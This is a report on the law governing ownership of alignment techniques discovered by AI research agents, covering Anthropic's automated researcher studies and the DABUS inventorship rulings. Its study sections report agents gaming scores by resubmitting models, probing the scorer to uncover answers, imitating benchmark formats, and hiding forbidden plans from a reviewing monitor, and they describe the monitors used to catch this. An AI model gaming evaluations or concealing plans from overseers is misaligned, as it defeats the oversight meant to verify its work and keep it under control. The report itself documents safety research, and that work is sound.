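# Who can own or restrict alignment techniques discovered by AI research agents

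## What can be owned in an alignment technique?

An alignment technique is a method, such as a way of training or testing a model, meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave as its makers and users intend. Until recently, people thought up these methods and ran the experiments on them, but AI research agents can now do much of that work. These agents are AI systems that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and act on the results with little human direction. Patent and copyright law were developed for human inventors and authors, and it is partly unsettled how far anyone can legally control a method that agents found. This matters for safety as well as business, because a technique that makes one company's models more honest may do the same for another company's models, if that company is allowed to use it.

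*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI research agents that run on Anthropic's Claude models and look for ways to fix faults in other models. One of the faults was deception, defined narrowly as a model stating something it knows to be false when a user pressures it. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for proposals from human researchers, who had no chance to revise theirs. If a rival company wanted to train its own models with the agents' best method for reducing deception ("the deception method"), who could legally stop it would depend on which part of the method it took and how it got that part.

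### The parts of a technique

The idea behind the deception method is to train a model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when a user asks neutrally, but it may name Sydney if the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer or if the text it has to continue already contains the mistake. Crude training of this kind would teach the model to ignore or contradict whatever a user adds to a question, including harmless instructions about format. To avoid this, the agent built pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it has to respond to whether the statement is true, not just to the presence of extra text.

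A recipe turns that idea into instructions. It specifies six kinds of training example, a small set of added weights (an "adapter") that changes only the model's attention layers, the parts that move information between words, and all the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The code is a self-contained program that carries out the recipe. The data are roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples, which the program assembles from a public collection of prompts called Dolly, short tables of common facts (16 capitals, 10 chemical symbols, 8 currencies and so on) and Gemma's own answers. Training produces weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, with the adapter merged into them. The written description is a "mini-paper" that the agent had to finish before it saw any result.

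A rival could take a technique's description, program, data or weights without taking the others. With the description alone, a competent team could write its own program, generate data from its own model and train its own weights, without copying any of Anthropic's.

### What each right lets its holder forbid

Four kinds of legal control can apply to an alignment technique, each to different parts of it. This section starts with US law because Anthropic is a US company. Other countries have the same four kinds, though the details differ.

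A patent comes closest to what people usually mean by owning an invention. The U.S. Code's *35 U.S.C. § 154. Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* gives the holder a right to stop everyone else from making, using, selling or offering to sell the invention in the United States, or importing it. A training method counts as a process, and a process patent also covers products made by that process. This probably does not include the finished model, because US courts have read "product" in a neighbouring provision to mean physical goods and not information. Using the recipe would still infringe, even if a rival had never seen Anthropic's code and had worked out the same recipe alone, since independent discovery is normally no defence to a patent claim. In exchange, the holder must publish a description full enough for others to follow. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) also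 charges three maintenance fees over the patent's life, and a missed payment can end it early.

A patent would therefore cover the idea as applied in the recipe, if the recipe met the other requirements for a patent. Trade secret law can protect every part of the technique. Under the U.S. Code, a trade secret can be almost any technical information, including methods and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. No government office has to approve a trade secret. Before publication, the idea, code, data and weights of the deception method could all have qualified. So could the log of the agents' more than 150 attempts, from which a rival could learn which approaches to skip.

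Trade secret law covers a broad range of information but gives the holder limited rights. The holder can act against theft, bribery, espionage and breach of confidence, and against people who use or pass on what they know came from such conduct. But the U.S. Code expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from its definition of "improper means", so a rival whose own agents find the same pairing of true and false statements may use it. Chen and colleagues printed the mini-paper in full and linked to public code, which ends any secrecy in what they released.

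Copyright restricts copying, adapting and distributing a work's expression, meaning its particular words or lines of code, but not using the method behind them. The U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* excludes ideas, procedures, processes and systems from protection, and *Circular 31*, a US Copyright Office leaflet, also lists formulas and algorithms as excluded. *Shadow Derivatives*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, recounts that in Baker v. Selden, a nineteenth-century case about a bookkeeping manual, the Supreme Court held that copyright in the manual gave no exclusive right in the bookkeeping system. Copyright in the mini-paper would likewise let its owner stop a rival from reprinting the text, but not from training a model with the method it describes.

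Even copyright is doubtful for text and code that an agent wrote. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), AI output is protected only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements, and supplying prompts is not enough. Chen and colleagues can claim copyright in whatever they wrote themselves, but the agent's program and mini-paper may have no copyright owner.

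The data and the weights are almost as hard to own. Copyright does not cover facts, so anyone can use the table of capitals. It protects a dataset only for an original selection and arrangement, which in this case the agent made. Whether copyright covers weights is disputed. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether a trainer's choices of data, algorithm and settings amount to authorship. *Shadow Derivatives* argues that weights are internal states of a system, which nobody can read as expression. The case against copyright looks stronger for the deception method, because an agent made most of the choices that a claim of authorship would rest on. The weights are also a modified copy of Google's Gemma, which comes with Google's own terms of use.

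A contract can forbid whatever its parties agree to forbid, including things that the other three rights do not restrict. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the example of a manufacturer that still uses an outdated process. The process is widely known, so it cannot be a trade secret, but a contract can still require employees not to reveal that the company uses it. An AI supplier can similarly make customers promise not to reverse-engineer its system, even though trade secret law alone would allow them to. However, a contract binds only the people who entered into it, so a laboratory that has made no agreement with Anthropic and reads a description of the deception method on a public website is not bound.

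| Right | Parts it can cover | What the holder can forbid | How long it lasts | How the holder loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | The idea as worked into a specific recipe | Using, making or selling the invention, even after independent discovery | 20 years from filing, enforceable once granted | Unpaid fees; a court ruling that the patent is invalid |
| Trade secret | Any part that stays secret | Theft, breach of confidence, and knowing use of what came from them | No fixed limit | The information becomes generally known, or the holder stops guarding it |
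| Copyright | Human-written text and code; possibly a dataset's arrangement; weights disputed | Copying the expression, but not using the method | For employees' work, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends sooner | The term ends, or the owner gives the work to the public |
| Contract | Any part the parties name | Whatever the other party promised not to do | As long as the terms provide | The term ends, or a court refuses to enforce it; outsiders were never bound |

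### From the inventor to the employer

Companies acquire most of their patent rights from inventors. The rights first belong to whoever conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and complete idea of the working invention in one's mind. An employment contract then transfers the rights to the employer, which can apply for a patent or keep the invention as a trade secret.

To own an invention, an organisation must get the inventor to transfer the rights, and some organisations have lost rights by getting this step wrong. *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a method of measuring HIV in blood. Mark Holodniy, a Stanford researcher, had agreed to assign his inventions to the university. He later went to a company, Cetus, to learn a laboratory technique, and signed an agreement there saying that he "do[es] hereby assign" his rights. The lower court held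 that the Cetus wording transferred his rights immediately, while Stanford had only a promise of a future transfer. Stanford argued that because federal money had paid for the research, the Bayh-Dole Act, which governs federally funded inventions, gave it title automatically. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that rights in an invention belong to the inventor and that the Act lets a university keep only the rights it has already acquired.

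Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds the Bayh-Dole Act Only Lets Employers Keep What They Already Have* (2011) explains that, without an agreement, an employer has no rights in an invention that an employee alone conceived. Greenberg Traurig (2011), another law firm, advised institutions to use a present assignment ("hereby assign") instead of a promise to assign. The contract wording matters more when several organisations share the work. Chen and Kirchner list Anthropic as their affiliation, and Wen lists the University of California, Berkeley. If the three had jointly invented the deception method and their contracts had assigned their shares to the two employers, either employer could have licensed the patent to a rival without asking the other, unless the two had agreed otherwise.

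All of this assumes that a person invented the technique. US patent law accepts only human inventors, and an AI agent signs no employment contract and has no rights to hand over. If no person conceived the deception method, there are no patent rights in it for an assignment clause to transfer to Anthropic, however well the clause is drafted.

Sarah Tishler, a partner at the law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that neither the federal trade secret statute nor the uniform act that nearly all US states have adopted requires a human creator. The federal statute defines the owner as the person or entity that holds rightful title, without explaining how title first arises. Tishler thinks the most likely owner is the company that deploys the AI, runs the computers and guards the results, though no court had decided the point when she wrote. Her reading seems sound, since protection under the statute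 depends on the information's value and secrecy, not on who had the idea. But a trade secret would not protect the company against a rival that discovers the technique independently.

### Owning, using and excluding

Owning a technique, being free to use it, and being able to stop others from using it are separate, and it is common to have one without the others.

According to the USPTO, a patent gives its owner only the right to exclude others, not the right to use the invention. The deception method trains its adapter with low-rank adaptation, a widely used technique that other researchers published in 2021. If someone held a valid patent on low-rank adaptation, a company with a patent on the deception method would still need that person's licence to run it. That person would also need the company's licence to run the method, so each could block the other. A patent owner cannot exclude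 the US government, which may use any patented invention without permission but owes the owner compensation.

A laboratory does not need to own a technique to be free to use it. If nobody holds a patent covering the deception method, any laboratory may train its models with it after reading the published description, even if Anthropic regards the method as its own.

Someone can also own a thing without being able to stop others from using it. In Trinidad v. OpenAI, decided in January 2026, a plaintiff claimed trade secrets in material she had developed through ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, but a federal court in California dismissed the claim because she had disclosed the material to OpenAI while developing it, and owning it did not satisfy the secrecy requirement.

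Contracts give control without ownership. According to *Shadow Derivatives*, AI suppliers commonly bar customers from using a system's output to train competing models, and they do this through conditions on access, so they don't need to claim the output as property. A laboratory that ran its research agents on another company's model could therefore own everything the agents produced and still have promised not to build a rival model with it.

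## How much of the discovery is made by AI agents?

When a test can score an alignment failure, AI agents can now do most of the work of finding a fix. They choose the approach, write the program, run the experiment and decide what to try next, while people choose the failure, build the tests and set the rules. The evidence comes mainly from two 2026 Anthropic studies, one in April on a single research problem and one in August that covered ten failures and produced the deception method.

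### How the August study worked

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that researchers already had ways to measure. Besides deception, they studied:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, where a disguised harmful request gets an answer
- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
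- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of a goal
- concealing uncertainty

They matched each failure with a small open model that showed it and had plenty of room to improve.

They also chose three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, for each failure. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the questions provoked the failure rather than a misunderstanding. They kept one more benchmark per failure hidden from the agents.

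A run began with four "librarian" agents, which searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, detailed enough for a reader to reproduce them. Five AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of everything the team had tried, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its first choice as a short paper. The software running the agents then froze this text so that an agent could not adjust its explanation to fit the score. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result and its code for the others to build on.

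A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code before training. It rejected any method that used benchmark questions or took training data from the agent or a larger model, so an agent could not write good answers and have the small model copy them. Another monitor rejected methods whose code did not match the mini-paper. A separate program scored the trained model and returned only totals.

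The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed. For one benchmark:

share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model's score)

If the untrained model scores 0.40, the trained model scores 0.85, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed 0.45 of a 0.60 gap, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% give 43%, compared with 63% for an ordinary average, and a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall. An agent therefore gained little by improving only the easiest benchmark. The harness also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

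### The deception method step by step

The winning program uses no model other than Gemma and works as follows:

1. It asks Gemma 280 general questions without any pressure and saves the answers. These answers become the training targets, so the method teaches Gemma to stand by what it already believes, whether or not the belief is correct.
2. It puts pressure on the same questions, some of them recast as text to complete. The target is still the saved answer. Unpressured copies go in too, to keep Gemma's ordinary answers stable.
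3. It plants false statements, which it makes by shifting the entries in its fact tables so that a country gets the wrong capital. The target is a fixed correction of three to five words followed by Gemma's own answer. Training goes over these examples twice.
4. It adds the matching true statements, whose targets have no correction.
5. It combines 44 questions with six format instructions each and keeps only those of Gemma's answers that a program confirms have followed the instruction. Some of the pressured examples also contain a harmless format instruction that Gemma has to obey.
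6. It mixes in ordinary requests, with Gemma's own earlier answers as targets, to preserve general ability.
7. It trains the adapter in a single pass over the data. Training raises the probability that Gemma gives to each successive piece of the target answer. It ignores the words of the prompt.

Like the agent's method, the best human proposal for deception trains Gemma to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure, and includes true statements as controls. The human proposal concentrates training on prompts where Gemma had given in to pressure, while the agent's method relies on matched true and false statements. Both mini-papers cite earlier published work on this kind of consistency training, some of it on Gemma-2-2B. The agent therefore contributed the matched pairs and the combination of parts, not the underlying idea.

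### How well the methods worked

The agents proposed 1,601 methods for the ten failures. According to Anthropic, the best method for each failure closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. The deception method closed 82% in the run that produced it, slightly below the average over several runs. Each top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

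The deception method looked less effective in an open-ended audit. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents a conversation meant to bring out bad behaviour and another rates its worst moment from 1 (safe) to 10. Untrained Gemma scored 7.5 for dishonesty, and the winning method brought this down to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to the safest rating. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well, at 5.4. Searching beyond that point raised the benchmark scores but produced no measurable gain in the audit.

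The check for side effects was also coarse. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them, including the deception method, lost between 9.5 and 12 points, even though the agent had added format examples to prevent this. A laboratory would have to measure this loss more precisely before using the method in a product.

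After the runs, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Ten methods imitated a benchmark's format and eight hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer, with some overlap between categories. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor might miss more cheating by agents that were.

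Claude Sonnet 5 also spent about 60 hours on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. In this trial the agent could create training data but not propose new training methods. The result does not show that an agent could replace all of Anthropic's alignment training, because the agent was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

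### Agents compared with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

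The size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends on the comparison. Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85% and 20%, compare the agents' best method with the average of six human ideas. Against the best human proposal, Anthropic puts the lead at 20%. The researchers also had no chance to tune their ideas, although the best deception proposal described its settings as "starting values to tune". The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, which inflates it because the scores are noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and that of a researcher at $150 an hour.

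They also tested whether the agents needed people to choose a direction for them. In 30 runs the agents started from one human idea, which they had to implement faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In another 30 runs the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas widened the search at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents in every run had read a survey of published research, most of it produced by people, so these results don't show that human ideas were useless.

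That research shaped what the agents proposed. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Chen and colleagues asked three Claude models to rate how novel the ideas were, on two scales from 1 to 100. One scale measured distance from earlier work and the other how surprising the idea would be to a researcher who knew that work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the study, give these averages:

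| Ideas rated | Distance from earlier work | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 human ideas | 45 | 42 |
| The agents' 7 winning methods | 42 | 36 |
| 30 typical agent ideas | 37 | 33 |

On the surprise scale, 21 to 40 means a predictable combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means a sensible adaptation that is not immediately obvious. The judges rated the human ideas slightly more inventive, but the differences were small, there were only seven winning methods, and the judges were AI models.

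The agents could also produce less predictable methods when required to. In two extra runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, the harness rejected any proposal with a surprise rating of 60 or below. The winning method's rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The novel methods matched or beat the benchmark scores from the ordinary runs, but in the Petri audit they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

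### The April study

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave agents a harder research problem and people a larger part in steering them. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The study measured the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

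Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, and scored 0.97 at a cost of roughly $18,000. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones. Even so, the agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

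Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes two further tests. The researchers first took the two best methods, which the agents had developed on chat data, and applied them to mathematics and coding. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Wen and colleagues measured a gain of half a point and think their way of reading the model's preferences may have been too simple. Anthropic concludes that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, so their methods may fail elsewhere.

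In April, people did influence where the agents looked, by giving each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that inspect a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these prompts, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. The April prompts pointed the nine agents in different directions without telling them what to build, whereas the August ideas were complete proposals, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Wen and colleagues also found that a large pool of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude, made results much worse.

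The April agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others working on the coding task ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

### Who did what

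For the deception method, the work divided as follows:

| Stage | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Chose deception and defined the behaviour to fix | None |
| Tests | Chose and checked the benchmarks | Graded some of the answers |
| Rules | Built the harness, set the time and computing limits, and banned copying from larger models | Checked each program against the rules |
| Earlier research | Produced most of it | Found and summarised it |
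| Method | None | Proposed it, explained it, and wrote the code and training data |
| Experiments | None | Trained the models, read the scores and revised the methods |
| Choice of winner | Set the rule: of the leading methods, take the one with the best hidden-benchmark score | Supplied the candidates |
| Further tests | Designed the audits and the trials on larger models | Played the auditor and the judge in Petri |

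Two of the human contributions came close to the method. The first was the briefing, which told the agents which benchmarks would count, how the untrained model scored on each and, in one line, what would improve the score. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, from the hallucination run, the advice was to answer with only what the passage states. That describes how the finished model should behave but not how to train it, so it may matter little for inventorship.

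The second was the choice of tests and limits, which decided what counted as a success. When Chen and colleagues scored three teams of agents on one jailbreak benchmark each, every team improved on its own benchmark, but almost none of the gain carried over to the others. In a larger run, they had 12 agents spend a week on ten safety problems at once in GLM-4-32B, an open model. The highest-scoring submission reached 48 on the combined score, but it refused more harmless requests than a limit people had set in advance allowed. The best permitted submission, which scored 22, won instead.

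This division of labour depends on having a score to optimise. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research has no clear measure of success and is hard for people to judge. Agents could therefore produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to such research. Anthropic has released its harness, so other laboratories can repeat this kind of search on measurable failures. On other problems, people would have to do much more of the judging themselves.

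## Can an AI system be the inventor?

An applicant could seek a patent on the deception method by naming the agent that found it as the inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, has tried this with a different AI system since 2018, in 18 countries and regional patent offices. Nearly all that have decided refused to accept a machine as an inventor, but they disagree about whether Thaler could name himself instead.

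### Two inventions with no human inventor

Thaler credits two inventions to his neural-network program, DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science). One is a food or drink container whose wall follows a fractal pattern of pits and bulges. Each pit on the outside forms a bulge on the inside, which lets containers lock together, improves grip and speeds up heating and cooling. The other, the "neural flame", is an emergency light that flashes about four times a second in a pattern meant to stand out from other lights.

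Thaler first applied for patents on both inventions in Britain, in October and November 2018. He and Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, bring these test cases through the Artificial Inventor Project. According to the project, they started in Britain because the patent office there can check whether an invention is new and not obvious before it asks who made it. Both applications passed that check, and Thaler then named DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner.

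Thaler says he conceived neither invention. He told the USPTO that any skilled person could have built them from DABUS's output. In a later European filing, he added that he had given DABUS only general training, that he had not created it to solve any particular problem, and that DABUS itself had identified what was new and important in its results. The American and British patent offices did not challenge this account, and the courts there took it as true. The rulings therefore settle the legal consequences if a machine invents alone, but they are not evidence that DABUS did. Anthropic's agents had more human direction than Thaler says DABUS had.

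### Thaler v. Vidal

Thaler filed patent applications for both inventions with the USPTO in July 2019. Where the form asked for the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He also submitted the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf and a document assigning all of DABUS's rights to himself. When the USPTO asked him to name a valid inventor, he contested the request, lost in a district court and appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals. Its decision in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) is the leading American ruling on AI inventors.

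Judge Stark, writing for three judges, considered only how the Patent Act defines an inventor, setting aside "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. Since 2011 the Act has defined the inventor as "the individual", or for joint work the "individuals collectively", who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention. The Act does not define "individual", but the Supreme Court had interpreted the word in another statute in Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority (2012). It held that the noun ordinarily means a human being, and that courts need some indication that Congress intended another meaning before they adopt one. The Dictionary Act, which defines common words for all federal statutes, supports the same reading. Its definition of "person" lists corporations, partnerships and similar bodies "as well as individuals", so an individual must be something other than a legal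 entity.

The judges found that the rest of the Patent Act also supported limiting inventorship to humans. An inventor must swear an oath that he or she believes "himself or herself" to be the original inventor. The judges reasoned that Congress would have added "itself" if it had wanted to allow non-human inventors. The court did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but it found nothing in the record to show that one can, and noted that Thaler had submitted the required statements himself.

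Thaler also argued that the Act grants patents to "whoever invents or discovers" something new and useful, and that "whoever" can include a company. The court replied that the same sentence makes patents subject to the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. Companies can infringe patents, but this does not mean they can invent, and the court had already held in earlier cases that corporations and sovereign states cannot be inventors. Thaler also argued that the Act forbids refusing a patent because of how the invention was made. The court answered that this rule concerns whether an invention is obvious, not who counts as its inventor.

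Thaler argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure. The court called this speculative and said that in any case it could not put a statute's general purpose above its clear words. Thaler also invoked the constitutional clause that allows Congress to grant patents to promote progress in science and the useful arts. The court answered that the clause gives Congress a power, which Congress used by passing the Patent Act. It added that Thaler had not argued, and could not argue, that limiting inventorship to humans was unconstitutional.

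The court said that it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance, which the USPTO has since addressed in guidance. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case in April 2023. Because the lower court's decision depends on the wording of one definition, Congress could reverse it by amending the Act, without settling whether machines can invent.

### Rulings in other countries

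Most other countries also decided in the DABUS cases that an AI system cannot be the inventor, although their laws are worded differently. They disagree on whether a person who says the machine did the inventing can be named as the inventor instead.

| Place | Naming DABUS | Naming Thaler instead |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused; final in April 2023 | No ruling |
| United Kingdom | Refused; final in December 2023 | Refused in 2025, because he still said that DABUS had conceived the invention |
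| European Patent Office | Refused in December 2021 | Possible in principle; refused in February 2026 because his statements conflicted |
| Germany | Refused in June 2024 | Accepted in June 2024; the application went back for further examination |
| Switzerland | Refused in June 2025 | Accepted in June 2025 |
| Japan | Refused; final in January 2025 | No ruling |
| Australia | One judge allowed it in 2021; a larger bench reversed this in April 2022, and the top court declined an appeal | No ruling |
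| South Africa | Patent granted in 2021 | Did not arise |
| India | Refused in April 2026 | No ruling, but owning the system does not make someone its inventor |

The most fully reasoned refusal is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), which unanimously held that an inventor must be a natural person. The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. It allows a patent to be granted to the inventor, to someone with a better legal claim, such as an employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Any right to a patent therefore depends on there being a human inventor. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, did not address whether the law should allow patents on inventions generated by machines. He did say that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed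 to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

According to Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, Thaler took up that suggestion two days after the judgment, naming himself on a related British application while still acknowledging DABUS's role. The High Court rejected this in September 2025, and the Court of Appeal declined to hear a further appeal.

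German law was more favorable to Thaler. The Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) explains that being an inventor is partly a matter of fact, because someone must have found something technically new, and partly a matter of law. Inventors acquire the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition, so only a natural person can be an inventor. But a person qualifies if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if it was not inventive in itself and the AI system made the main contribution. The court believed that applicants could always find such a person, because no known system searches for technical solutions without human preparation or influence.

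Thaler had offered the German court several ways of filling in the form. The court rejected both naming DABUS as the inventor and naming no inventor. It also rejected naming Thaler while adding to the description that DABUS had created the invention, because this left it unclear whether the machine was his tool or the real inventor. It accepted "Stephen L. Thaler, PhD", followed by a statement that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The Artificial Inventor Project interprets the decision as requiring only that a person *cause* an invention. This goes somewhat too far, since the court left open whether owning or building the system is enough or whether the person must do something closer to the invention, such as training the system for it, starting the search or choosing among the results.

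The Swiss Federal Administrative Court took a similar line. According to the court's summary of its judgment, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), an inventor must contribute to the AI process and recognise that there is an invention. *AI cannot be an inventor*, an account of the case by the law firm Lenz & Staehelin, reports that Thaler met this test because he had trained DABUS, supplied data and dealt with its output. The Swiss patent office, which had objected that owning the machine was not a sufficient contribution, did not appeal.

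The European Patent Office, which examines applications for most of Europe, ruled in 2021 that "a machine is not an inventor". According to Patently-O's *DABUS AI Again Denied European Patent* (2024), its appeal board relied on the ordinary meaning of "inventor", a person who invents. The board added that it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of a device from naming himself as inventor, so Thaler tried that in a new application.

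Thaler lost again in the European Patent Office's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026). The appeal board agreed that people can be inventors of AI-generated inventions if they made a causal contribution, but did not say how large the contribution must be. Thaler's form named him as the inventor, but an attached note stated that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The board held that an office reading both could not tell who the inventor was supposed to be. Softer wording, that Thaler had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, failed for the same reason. The German phrase that had succeeded in Germany also failed, partly because the European form is for applicants who are not the sole inventor. Thaler finally offered his name with no comment, which appeared to solve the problem, but the board refused to admit this version because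 he could have filed it earlier.

The South African patent carries much less weight than its novelty suggests. In Managing IP's *DABUS*, Abbott called it "a key step" towards encouraging people to build and use inventive AI. But South Africa does not examine whether an invention is new or obvious. The Artificial Inventor Project points out that the office checks formalities, including the inventor's name, while Kangxin says it does not examine claims about inventorship in international applications like Thaler's. Either way, no court weighed the arguments before the patent was granted. When Thaler cited it in the United States, the Federal Circuit replied that the South African office was not interpreting American law.

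Australia came closest to accepting the argument in court. In 2021, Justice Beach of the Federal Court held that a machine could be an inventor, but a larger bench of the same court overturned him. According to *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), an Australian lawyer's commentary on IPwars, the British judges took Thaler's account of DABUS at face value, while Australia's top court did not.

As of March 2026, the Artificial Inventor Project also listed final refusals in Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, and refusals under appeal in Brazil, Canada, China, New Zealand and South Korea. India refused a month later. *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026) reports that the Indian office also found the container obvious, although it had passed Britain's preliminary check.

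Lawmakers have shown little interest in dropping the requirement that inventors be human. *UK Decides AI Cannot Patent Inventions* (AI, Data & Analytics Network) reports that the UK office kept it after a consultation in which many experts doubted that AI could yet invent without human help. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) found that the United States, the European Union and India all still required human inventors in September 2026.

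### Does owning the machine mean owning its inventions?

Thaler separately argued that he owned what DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, which did not require DABUS to hold any rights. This argument relies on the doctrine of accession, under which new property belongs to the owner of the property that produced it, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. The Artificial Inventor Project also gives the examples of fruit from a tree, paintings from a 3D printer and bitcoin from a mining computer. Thaler also argued that he was the first person to possess the inventions.

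In Britain, the Patents Act lets a patent go to someone entitled to the invention by a "rule of law", and Thaler argued that accession was such a rule. The UK Supreme Court rejected this for two reasons. First, "the invention" in the Act means something that a person devised, so without a human inventor there was nothing for the rule to transfer. Second, accession applies to tangible things that come from other tangible things, whereas DABUS had produced concepts and descriptions. Owning DABUS therefore gave Thaler no right to apply for a patent on what it produced.

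The argument from the wording of the Act is the stronger of the two. Someone could dispute the limit to tangible things, because the Project's examples include bitcoin and the goodwill of a business. But even if accession covered ideas, the Act would still require an inventor who is a person. The Federal Circuit did not rule on the ownership argument, since the applications had already failed for lack of an inventor. Justice Beach accepted that the machine's owner had the clearest claim, but his decision no longer stands. The Indian office ruled that owning the system, its source code or its hardware does not establish inventorship.

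If a legislature adopted the ownership rule, it would also have to say which owner it meant. Thaler developed, owned and used DABUS, so his cases never required a choice between those roles, and Anthropic likewise filled all three for its agents. But a laboratory that rents a model from one company and computers from another would face competing claims. A rule that favoured the model's owner could give AI suppliers patent rights in their customers' discoveries.

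### Should the law recognise AI inventors?

Abbott and Thaler argue that patents on AI-generated inventions would serve the same ends as other patents. Such patents would encourage people to build and use inventive machines, give companies a reason to publish results they might otherwise keep confidential, and help bring inventions to market. Abbott and Thaler give the example of medicine, where most of the cost comes from clinical testing, so a company may need a patent to recover its spending however the drug was discovered.

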